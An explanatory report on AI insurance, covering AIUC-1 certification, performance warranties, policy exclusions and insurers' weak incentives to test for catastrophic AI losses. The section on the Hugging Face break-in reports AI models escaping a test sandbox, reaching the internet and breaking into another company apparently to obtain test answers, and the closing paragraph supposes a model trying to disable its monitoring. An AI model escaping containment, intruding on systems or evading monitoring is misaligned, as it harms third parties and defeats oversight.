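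AIUC-1 is weakest on the largest harms. Its two "society" requirements cover the misuse of an agent for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe, and they let a developer "implement or document" its guardrails. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about earlier certifications, warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy such requirements.

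He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The developer decides which agent to submit and which tools and data the audit covers, so it could get a cautious version certified and sell a more powerful one. AIUC does have a definition, which it proposed to the Financial Stability Board. Buyers can protect themselves by checking that the certificate covers the agent they plan to use, with the same tools and model.

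### From application to certificate

Cursor, a company whose AI agents write software, has described its own certification in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, a post by Moras on the company's website.

A developer starts by filling in a questionnaire with an approved auditor to settle which requirements apply. An agent that only employees use and that has little access to data must meet fewer requirements than one that talks to the public. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, reviewed Cursor's written controls and checked that Cursor had put them into practice.

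Testers then ran several thousand scenarios in two rounds to check whether Cursor's agents would write insecure code, reveal secrets such as passwords, run dangerous commands or delete data. AIUC has added requirements for coding agents in these areas, as well as requirements on how agents identify themselves and connect to outside tools.

Cursor passed, and to keep its certificate it must be retested at least every quarter and fully audited every year. The testers used a typical business set-up with Cursor's safeguards switched on, including rules that each customer can write for itself. A customer that writes no such rules therefore has less protection than the tested version had.

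CompliancePoint estimates that the process takes five to ten weeks for a company that already manages its AI carefully. The voice-software company ElevenLabs reports that one of its customers finished in four weeks.

According to Zeltser, the outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The developer chooses the auditor and, as with UL, pays to have its own product examined. The available auditors now include BSI, the British standards body, which offers the same audit of controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

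This choice could weaken the audits. Zeltser compares them with SOC 2, a common audit of how software companies protect data, where some auditors have won business by promising fast, easy audits. AIUC could stop approving a lax auditor. But it approves auditors on its own authority, whereas auditors for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, answer to separate accreditation bodies.

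Moras doesn't say how many scenarios Cursor's agents failed in the first round, though the company offers a report with detailed results. Fixing an agent between rounds makes it safer, but if AIUC publishes only the final passes, outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are. A first-round failure rate would help them judge, as it does for UL's early tests.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and many of the tests were modelled on real failures of other AI systems.

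The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent telling a customer something false. The policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

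In its announcement, ElevenLabs doesn't name the insurers or state the policy's limit or exclusions. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, a trade-press report, repeats the company's phrase "leading insurers", and TBPN Digest calls them traditional insurers. AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million when it launched in 2025, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but the limit for ElevenLabs could be different.

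The limit matters because many agents share the same technology. ElevenLabs says it powers more than three million. If a faulty update caused a $1,000 loss at 2% of them, the total would be $60 million, more than AIUC's advertised maximum. Neely mentions that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would pay for a quarter of that, and the insurer would have no financial stake in the rest.

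Exclusions could reduce the insurers' stake further. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the underlying AI model's supplier. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. The advice makes sense for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but it also removes much of the insurer's reason to pay for tests of the suppliers' models.

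It is also unclear how much ElevenLabs' tests reveal about a particular customer's agent. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform begin up to 75% of the way to their own certificates. However, a customer who connects an agent to a payment system adds a risk that wasn't there when ElevenLabs tested the platform. AIUC similarly argued to the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a company has its agent under control.

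### Setting premiums from test scores

Dattani told the podcast that AI changes too quickly for insurers to wait for claims before setting prices, because most of the historical data comes from before large language models. Insurers also don't see many of the losses, since small companies absorb the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars they lose to an AI mistake.

An underwriter's general impression of a customer may not help much either. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that underwriters are too optimistic.

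AIUC uses test results in place of some of the missing claims data. Dattani describes these results as a large pool of synthetic data that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. Trout and colleagues call the scores "quasi-actuarial data" and recommend that insurers use them, along with facts about the system's design and safeguards, to set premiums.

An insurer needs more than a test score to set a price. For example, suppose a shop's agent handles a million conversations a year and, in tests, gives a false answer to 2% of awkward questions about refunds. Customers ask such a question in one conversation out of 100, and a quarter of the false answers cost the shop money, at an average of $400 each. The agent would then give 200 false answers a year, 50 of which would cause a loss, and the expected annual loss would be $20,000.

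The 2% came from the test. The insurer can count the conversations, but it has to estimate how often customers ask awkward questions, how often a false answer causes a loss and how large the loss is. If customers ask awkward questions five times as often as the insurer assumed, the expected loss is $100,000, even though the test score is the same. Claims data would correct this kind of mistake, so insurers will need it before long.

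Tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Suppose ElevenLabs' agents made a serious mistake once in every 10,000 conversations, and the tests were no harder than ordinary use. There would be about a 56% chance that 5,835 tests found none. But if three million agents each had 100 conversations a year, they would make 30,000 such mistakes a year. AIUC's tests are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so they should find faults faster, but this difference also makes it more difficult to estimate yearly losses from their results.

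Insurers could test whether the scores predict losses by recording each agent's score before its policy begins and then comparing claims. They would have to allow for how much work each agent did and what kind, since an agent that handles payments can lose more money than one that books appointments. The comparison would also need a lot of policies. If 1% of 1,000 high-scoring agents and 2% of 1,000 low-scoring agents had a claim in a year, insurers would see ten claims against twenty, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten.

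Insurers would have more data if they also counted near misses. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, including which safeguard prevented the loss. If agents with low scores had many more near misses, insurers would have some evidence within months that the scores reflect risk, although a near miss doesn't show how much a real failure would have cost.

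Another difficulty with the comparison is that every agent with an AIUC-1 policy has passed the test. If their scores are all similar, the scores may not predict claims even if the test is good at keeping out dangerous agents. Insurers would learn more if they also followed agents that failed and went on sale anyway.

No public figures seem to link AIUC-1 scores to claims yet. Kvist told Goldman that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. That is a prediction, and insurers can give discounts without loss figures to support them, as American fire insurers did for sprinklers.

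Scores also go out of date when the agent changes. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, new tools, wider permissions or different instructions can all be reasons to reassess an agent. Under AIUC-1, the developer must test some changes itself, but up to three months may pass before the next outside tests. An insurer could make the policy conditional on a new test after any major change, though developers who update their agents every week would probably object.

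### Comparing AIUC with UL and Factory Mutual

Kvist told Goldman that independent bodies, not Toyota, run car crash tests. The car insurers' institute is independent of carmakers because insurers fund it. AIUC depends on fees from the companies it tests, so its funding is closer to UL's after manufacturers took over paying for it.

UL, though, didn't sell insurance. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the policies. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC can lose a certificate fee, the fees for later tests and the sale of a policy if it judges a company strictly.

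Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrowers pay for the ratings, and this contributed to the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. Dattani adds that insurers don't want a standard that is too strict, since nobody would then buy the insurance.

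The reply holds if AIUC pays a large enough share of the claims. Suppose AIUC would earn $65,000 in test fees and policy commission by passing a doubtful agent, and the agent is expected to cause $200,000 of claims. If AIUC pays 10% of those claims and its partner insurers pay the rest, its expected cost is $20,000, leaving it an expected gain of $45,000 from passing the agent. AIUC would do better financially by refusing the agent only if it had to pay more than about a third of the claims.

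AIUC hasn't said publicly how it divides losses with the insurers behind the ElevenLabs policy. Even if its own share is small, those insurers have a reason to check its work, and AIUC would have little to sell if they withdrew. But they may need several years of claims to discover that the tests were too easy, and a start-up under pressure to grow could sell many certificates in that time.

AIUC's argument has a bigger problem when a developer takes the certificate but doesn't buy AIUC's insurance, because AIUC then pays no claim if the agent fails. Its reputation still suffers, but so did the rating agencies'. Moras announced Cursor's certificate but mentioned no insurance. Outsiders would need to know how many certified agents AIUC also insures to judge how strong the founders' reply is.

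Factory Mutual (FM) is a closer precedent for AIUC than UL is, because it also certifies products for a fee and insures some of the factories that use them. But FM has a large stake in the losses, since one bad fire could cost it more than its certification business earns in a decade. FM also differs from AIUC in belonging to its policyholders rather than to founders and investors.

AIUC lacks the market power that helped UL be strict, because most AI developers can still sell their agents without AIUC-1. Zeltser thinks the best reason to get the certificate is that buyers ask for it. If AIUC fails too many agents now, developers may ignore the standard before buyers start to ask for it.

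Those buyers could also keep AIUC strict. More than 100 security chiefs and risk managers from large American companies contributed to the standard, according to Moras, and some of them will presumably decide which agents their companies buy. They gain nothing from a lenient audit, and their companies may have to pay for whatever the policy leaves out. The insurers and city inspectors who relied on UL's label were in a similar position, but they could see when a building had burned down, whereas a business may not notice for months that its agent has been giving people wrong answers.

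## AI performance warranties and exclusions in ordinary business policies

Since 2018, years before AIUC existed, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure to companies that sell AI software. It insures a simpler promise, in which the seller guarantees its customers a measured level of accuracy. If the software does worse, Munich Re covers what the seller owes them. The contract sets out in advance how to count mistakes, so a customer does not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

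Only a few insurers test AI so they can cover it. Many more cover it unintentionally, under policies that don't mention it, and since 2025 a growing number have obtained permission to exclude it.

### How a performance warranty works

Suppose a company sells software that reads invoices. Before backing it, an insurer tests the software on 10,000 invoices and finds 200 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. The seller then promises customers that the rate will not exceed 3% over a year. If it does, the insurer pays $5 for each mistake above that rate, the cost of having a clerk correct it, up to $100,000 per customer. One customer processes a million invoices a year.

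| Error rate | Mistakes | Mistakes above the 3% trigger | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 6% | 60,000 | 30,000 | $100,000 (the limit) |

The customer always pays to correct the first 30,000 mistakes, so the trigger works like a deductible. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of the 4% error rate and a 2% chance of the 6% rate, its expected payout is $7,000 a year.

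A larger test gives the insurer a more precise estimate of the error rate. If it had tried only 500 invoices and found ten mistakes, the measured rate would still be 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, so backing a promise of 3% would be risky. With 10,000 invoices, the range narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. The insurer therefore gains directly from a bigger test, and its rivals get little of the benefit because the result concerns one product that it covers.

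The seller pays for the testing through its premium, but the insurer decides what promise it will back and loses money if that promise is too optimistic. Hartford Steam Boiler worked in a similar way, insuring the boilers it inspected.

A warranty gives the insurer a reason to test only what the seller has promised. If the software reads a $90 invoice as $900,000 and the customer pays that amount, the error counts as one mistake under the warranty, worth $5. Someone also has to know the right answer to identify a mistake. A clerk can check an invoice, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot gave bad advice.

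Munich Re's actual policies follow the same pattern. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that aiSure's premiums rise with how much customers use the software, that each guarantee has its own limit, and that regular reports help Munich Re notice if many products start to fail together. Cyber insurers mostly base premiums on the policyholder's revenue rather than use.

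The main risk aiSure covers is model drift, in which software becomes less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data. The invoice reader, for example, might make more errors as suppliers change their layouts. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared insurance products with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent risk. Insurers may be choosing risks that are easy to measure over those that do the most harm, although public records would miss most drift because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

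Munich Re doesn't publish aiSure's claims, so outsiders can't tell after eight years how often the tested software broke its promises.

### Start-ups and insurers that cover AI by name

Affirmative coverage is insurance explicitly written and priced to cover AI losses. The start-up Armilla sells it as a product warranty, which helps AI companies reassure large customers, and as a liability policy, which covers poor performance, hallucinations and breaches of regulations. The insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital back the liability policy, which launched in April 2025 and has had a limit of $25 million since January 2026. Armilla draws on public catalogues of AI failures and attacks on AI systems to price the warranty.

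Testudo, another start-up backed by Lloyd's of London, began selling policies in January 2026 to medium and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policy covers legal claims against the business, so a company that loses money because of its chatbot's mistake but isn't sued would need different cover.

Both start-ups are managing general agents, which choose customers and set terms on behalf of the insurers that provide the money. If Armilla overrates a product, Chaucer and Axis Capital pay the claims.

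Hartford Steam Boiler, which Munich Re owns, has joined the market too. In March 2026 it launched an AI liability policy for small businesses.

Some insurers have added AI to cyber policies instead. In October 2024, AXA XL introduced an addition that covers corrupted training data, the use of training data without the right to it, and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop their own generative AI, so it doesn't cover a business that only uses ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can examine how a customer built and tested its own model, but not one supplied by another company.

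AI suppliers give the businesses that rent their models little protection against the models' mistakes. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company paid $60,000 in that period and a mistake by the model cost it $2 million, it could recover at most 3% of its loss. Suppliers do generally promise to defend customers against copyright claims, though.

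Many newer offers depend on questions rather than tests. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer manages its AI before they offer cover. As with cyber questionnaires, an honest answer about a company's rules doesn't show how often its AI makes mistakes. CFC added explicit AI wording to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and could determine the insurer's position for 461 combinations. The insurer advertised cover in 53% of these, the policy did not mention the danger in 28%, and it excluded the danger in 20%. They relied largely on marketing and warn that they would have found much less cover in actual contracts. None of the AI insurance products they studied has a published claims record, so there is no public evidence yet that testing customers' AI has reduced losses.

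### Silent coverage

Most insured AI losses probably fall under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The insurer may have to pay under the shop's general liability policy, even if it wrote the policy before such chatbots existed.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage, according to CSIS. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, reports that most of it is in cyber, general liability, technology and directors' policies. AIUC, which led the study, sells insurance that explicitly covers AI agents, so it benefits if insurers and their customers worry about silent coverage.

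Silent coverage gives insurers a financial stake in how their customers use AI, but they do little about it. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinion, the organisers warned, because underwriters collect little data on customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues add that claims under silent coverage are scattered among departments, so no team builds up expertise.

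AI losses are also hard to count because they are scattered across different types of policy. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but it is not among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data, according to Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). Allianz says that confirmed AI losses are low but that insurers record many others as cyber, directors' or product liability claims. Michael Daum, who runs its AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but he can't know how many losses insurers have missed because most of them don't track AI claims.

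In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published a study of insurers' filings with state regulators. Romanosky also contributed to AIUC's report. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), they found that some insurers exclude AI and some cover it, but the largest group, identified by elimination, has taken no position. Customers of these insurers might be covered, but they may have to fight their insurer to find out.

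Deepfake fraud could lead to disputes over coverage. In 2024 criminals used a faked video call with an executive to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. A business with Coalition's deepfake cover could claim for the cost of responding to a similar fraud, but it would have to claim for the stolen money under its crime policy. That policy might require a "direct" communication, and it is unsettled whether a faked video call counts as one.

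### The exclusions introduced since 2025

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| ISO form | What it removes if generative AI caused the harm |
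|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and finished work |

Under CG 40 47, the shop would have no cover for the injury to the customer hurt by the fumes. Under CG 40 48, it would still be covered for that injury, but not if the chatbot defamed a rival shop.

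ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition does not distinguish a chatbot that answers questions from an agent that acts on its own, although an agent can do more damage. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. An accountant sued over a wrong tax return might lose her cover because the plaintiff alleged that her software had an AI feature, whether or not the feature caused the mistake. The exclusion also applies to what a company says about AI. According to RAND, an executive would have no cover if investors sued him for exaggerating the company's AI or for failing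 to disclose it.

Insurers can also cover AI-related losses but cap what they will pay for them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. A customer could easily miss such a cap until making a claim.

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. AI exclusions led the year's filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents.

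But an insurer can get an exclusion approved and never use it. AIG obtained the option to use one and said it had no current plans to do so. ISO's standard forms in general appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions, so the number of businesses that have lost cover is unknown. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that because filings are rising, she expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon.

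A grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these exclusions have little to do with AI. A policy against employment claims, for example, wouldn't pay for a patent dispute whether or not AI was involved. The other 22 combinations average about one and a half policies per risk, which may be normal.

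John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a commercial reason to object. Still, wording as broad as Berkley's could leave a customer unsure what its policy covers, because so much ordinary software now includes AI.

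### What the incidents and lawsuits show

Romanosky and Robinson also examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes made up 599 of the incidents (84%), but in 150 of the lawsuits (60%), plaintiffs accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly.

Businesses that merely use AI barely appear in these figures, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Yet these businesses are the main buyers of the ordinary policies that insurers are changing. Insurers are probably excluding some losses that have not happened yet and others that have happened out of public view. A company that refunds a customer after a chatbot's mistake, for example, has no reason to announce it.

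The losses also vary too much in size for an insurer to get a useful average from them. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The most widely quoted figure on lawsuits is a 978% rise in American cases involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025. It comes from a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with MIT and Testudo, described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo, which compiled the data, sells cover against such lawsuits. The count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it starts before ChatGPT existed. The 137% increase between 2024 and 2025 is a better measure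 of current growth.

Incidents have risen more slowly. The broker WTW found that they grew about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). The Stanford AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024. Business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so recorded incidents per dollar spent fell by roughly 60%. This decline is encouraging only for insurers that charge according to how much their customers use AI.

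### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, stolen passwords or other credentials, and moved around inside for about four days. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its AI models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they apparently expected to find the answers to the test. They did not touch customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million in computing power to help the wider community defend itself. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

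If a similar break-in caused a large loss, each insurer could argue that someone else should pay. The victim's cyber insurer would probably accept that an intrusion had occurred, pay for the investigation and then try to recover the money from the developer. The developer's cyber policy might cover the actions of a "user", but if it defines a user as an employee or contractor, an AI model acting on its own may not count. After the incident, about 700 security chiefs helped write advice for companies, which included checking that definition.

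The developer's other policies might not pay either. General liability insurance mainly covers physical harm, and an ISO exclusion could remove even that coverage. Technology liability insurance is designed for mistakes in a company's products and services, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. An insurer that expects another policy to pay has little reason to test whether a developer can contain its models.

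In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and a failure at a major AI supplier. They said each would involve different policies but did not name them, according to Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026).

### Will exclusions lead to tested cover?

Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", with businesses noticing the gap and buying separate cover. Munich Re would benefit because it sells that cover, but cyber insurance developed in this way. Insurers excluded computer losses from ordinary policies, and a specialist market formed to cover them. That took about 20 years, and critics say the market has done little to improve security.

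A Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries supports the prediction. More than 90% wanted cover for AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, 10% of a $50,000 premium is only $5,000, which would have to fund claims as well as testing. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

CSIS is more pessimistic and describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". Most have asked for the right to refuse cover instead of telling customers which safeguards would qualify them for it. An insurer that excludes AI pays no AI claims, so it learns little about which safeguards work. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions correct a pricing mistake, but they see no clear way for insurers that leave the market to return.

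Which prediction comes true probably depends on the type of loss. Leung and colleagues found eight products that cover hallucinations, so a business that loses this cover can look for a replacement, and some of the sellers will test its AI. They found none that cover "shadow AI" (AI that employees use without permission), although several exclusions apply to it, so those exclusions create unmet demand.

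Replacement cover may also be worse than the cover the business lost. Most specialist insurers cap theirs at $25 million to $50 million. RAND found no separate AI policies among those filed with state regulators, so buyers must use a less regulated part of the market, where they can have less protection if the insurer goes bankrupt.

Insurers were learning little about AI risks before the exclusions arrived. Under silent coverage they paid for AI losses without identifying them, and few asked how their customers used AI. Removing that cover may make some businesses more careful, because they would have to pay for AI losses themselves. But that incentive is weak for a company that can't pay for the harm it causes, and its victims could be left with nothing.

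Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they sell, what they charge and how much they pay in claims, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. If insurers also had to report how many of their policies exclude AI, regulators could see how many businesses had replaced the cover they lost.

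## Why insurers have little reason to test for the largest AI losses

Most specialist AI insurers stop paying at $25 million to $50 million. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could cause a loss thousands of times larger. If criminals used one of its models to make a biological weapon, for example, the damage might reach $100 billion. The developer's insurer would pay only up to its policy limit, however large the damage.

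### A test worth $50 million to society

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and its insurer covers at most $500 million. A new test finds faults, and the developer halves that chance by repairing them. The expected loss drops from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the test is worth $50 million a year to society. The insurer's expected claims drop from $500,000 a year to $250,000. If the test costs $1 million a year, the insurer loses $750,000 a year by paying for it.

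The developer has more at stake than its insurer. If it could pay $20 billion before going bankrupt, and a court made it pay, the benefit of the test would divide like this:

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Yearly value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.5 billion | $250,000 |
| Developer | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $79.5 billion | $39.75 million |

If a developer believed these numbers, it would pay $1 million for the test. But it would turn down a $15 million test, even though society would gain more than three times the cost.

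The policy limit also affects which tests an insurer prefers. If the developer's chatbot had a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, halving that chance would save the insurer $500,000 a year. That is twice what the insurer saves from the catastrophe test, though it would prevent only a hundredth as much expected harm. An insurer with one team of testers would sensibly assign them to the chatbot.

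A much higher limit would not fully solve the problem, because an insurer can go bankrupt too. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so a loss with a 0.1% annual chance, or one year in 1,000, falls outside them on its own. An insurer that promised $100 billion but owned only $10 billion could lose no more than $10 billion, and it would value the test based on that smaller loss.

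### What insurance the developers have

In October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich, who heads cyber risk at OpenAI's broker, Aon, said the insurance market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers, PYMNTS reported.

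OpenAI has discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the investor money it might use at about $60 billion, two hundred times its reported cover. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so OpenAI would keep its full financial incentive to prevent losses. But it would have no outside insurer to demand a test or refuse cover after a bad result.

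Anthropic has also had to use its own money to help pay its copyright settlement. It gave investors a broader warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", it said, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

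Better tests could help insurers that lack the expertise to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but they won't give an insurer enough capital to pay for a catastrophe.

Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence of an insurance shortage, which Aon's head of cyber risk had described a year earlier. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These could cost it more than any policy would pay.

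Even a policy's headline limit can overstate the cover. Trout explains that insurers often set a lower limit for each claim, and that they treat all lawsuits arising from one error as a single claim. If the limit per claim is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. He also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a model helped attackers shut down a power grid, the insurer would probably owe nothing, so a test that prevented the attack would not save it any money.

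### Could the developers pay for a catastrophe themselves?

A developer rich enough to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test even without an insurer. In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay if they suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most he thought any company could insure commercially, but many start-ups would go bankrupt. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money.

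Anthropic is now much richer. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that. A $100 billion judgment would leave $31 billion. The company has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left, and investors might not want to replace the money after a disaster. Anthropic therefore no longer looks judgment-proof for a $20 billion accident, but it probably still is for a $100 billion one.

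OpenAI's position was harder to judge. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by its own projections it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Trout thought its ability to pay would depend on whether investors responded to a huge liability by putting in more money or pulling out. He considered Elon Musk's xAI financially safer, partly because of Musk's personal fortune. That seems too generous, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts.

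Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay was not the main problem. His gut feeling is that neither Musk nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on the race for customers, in which research on rare disasters brings a company no quick advantage. Anthropic warns in its filing that delaying a model for more tests could harm its competitive position, which fits this explanation.

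If he is right, an insurer could make even a rich developer more careful by charging it a yearly premium for a remote danger, but only if the policy covered that danger.

### One model behind thousands of claims

Thousands of businesses may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of them for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. But if a single defect in the shared model would cause every claim, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

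This accumulation risk gives the insurer a strong reason to test the model. Halving the chance of the defect would save it $50 million a year, and a single test would protect all 10,000 policies. Its incentive is 200 times that of the insurer that sold the developer one $500 million policy.

Few insurers would keep such a risk, though, because they would need about $10 billion of capital to survive the bad year. An insurer that follows Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude failures at the model's supplier no longer gains the $50 million. More testing would reduce accumulation risk, but the insurers that cover a supplier's customers usually have no contract with the supplier and can't demand access to its model.

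### Setting a price without a record of losses

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes, and claims from small accidents may be a poor guide to large ones. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. An insurer could collect data on a thousand refund disputes without learning how often a model might help someone build a weapon. Testers can fill part of this gap by looking for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to cause a loss.

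Test results for an AI model don't stay valid for long. A boiler inspector, by contrast, could reasonably wait months between visits because metal usually corrodes slowly. In the opening example, halving the chance of a catastrophe saved the insurer $250,000 a year. If the developer replaces its model after four months and the new model needs a fresh test, each test saves the insurer only about $83,000. Testing more often would keep the insurer's information current but would cost more.

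An underwriter would ideally set a premium using the probability of a claim. Suppose testers find that a model tries to disable its monitoring in one run out of 1,000. The underwriter must still estimate how often a real attempt would go unnoticed, and how often an unnoticed attempt would do enough damage to exhaust a $500 million policy. If the best estimate of the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.1%, but each of those two estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the expected claim could be anything from $5,000 to $50 million a year.

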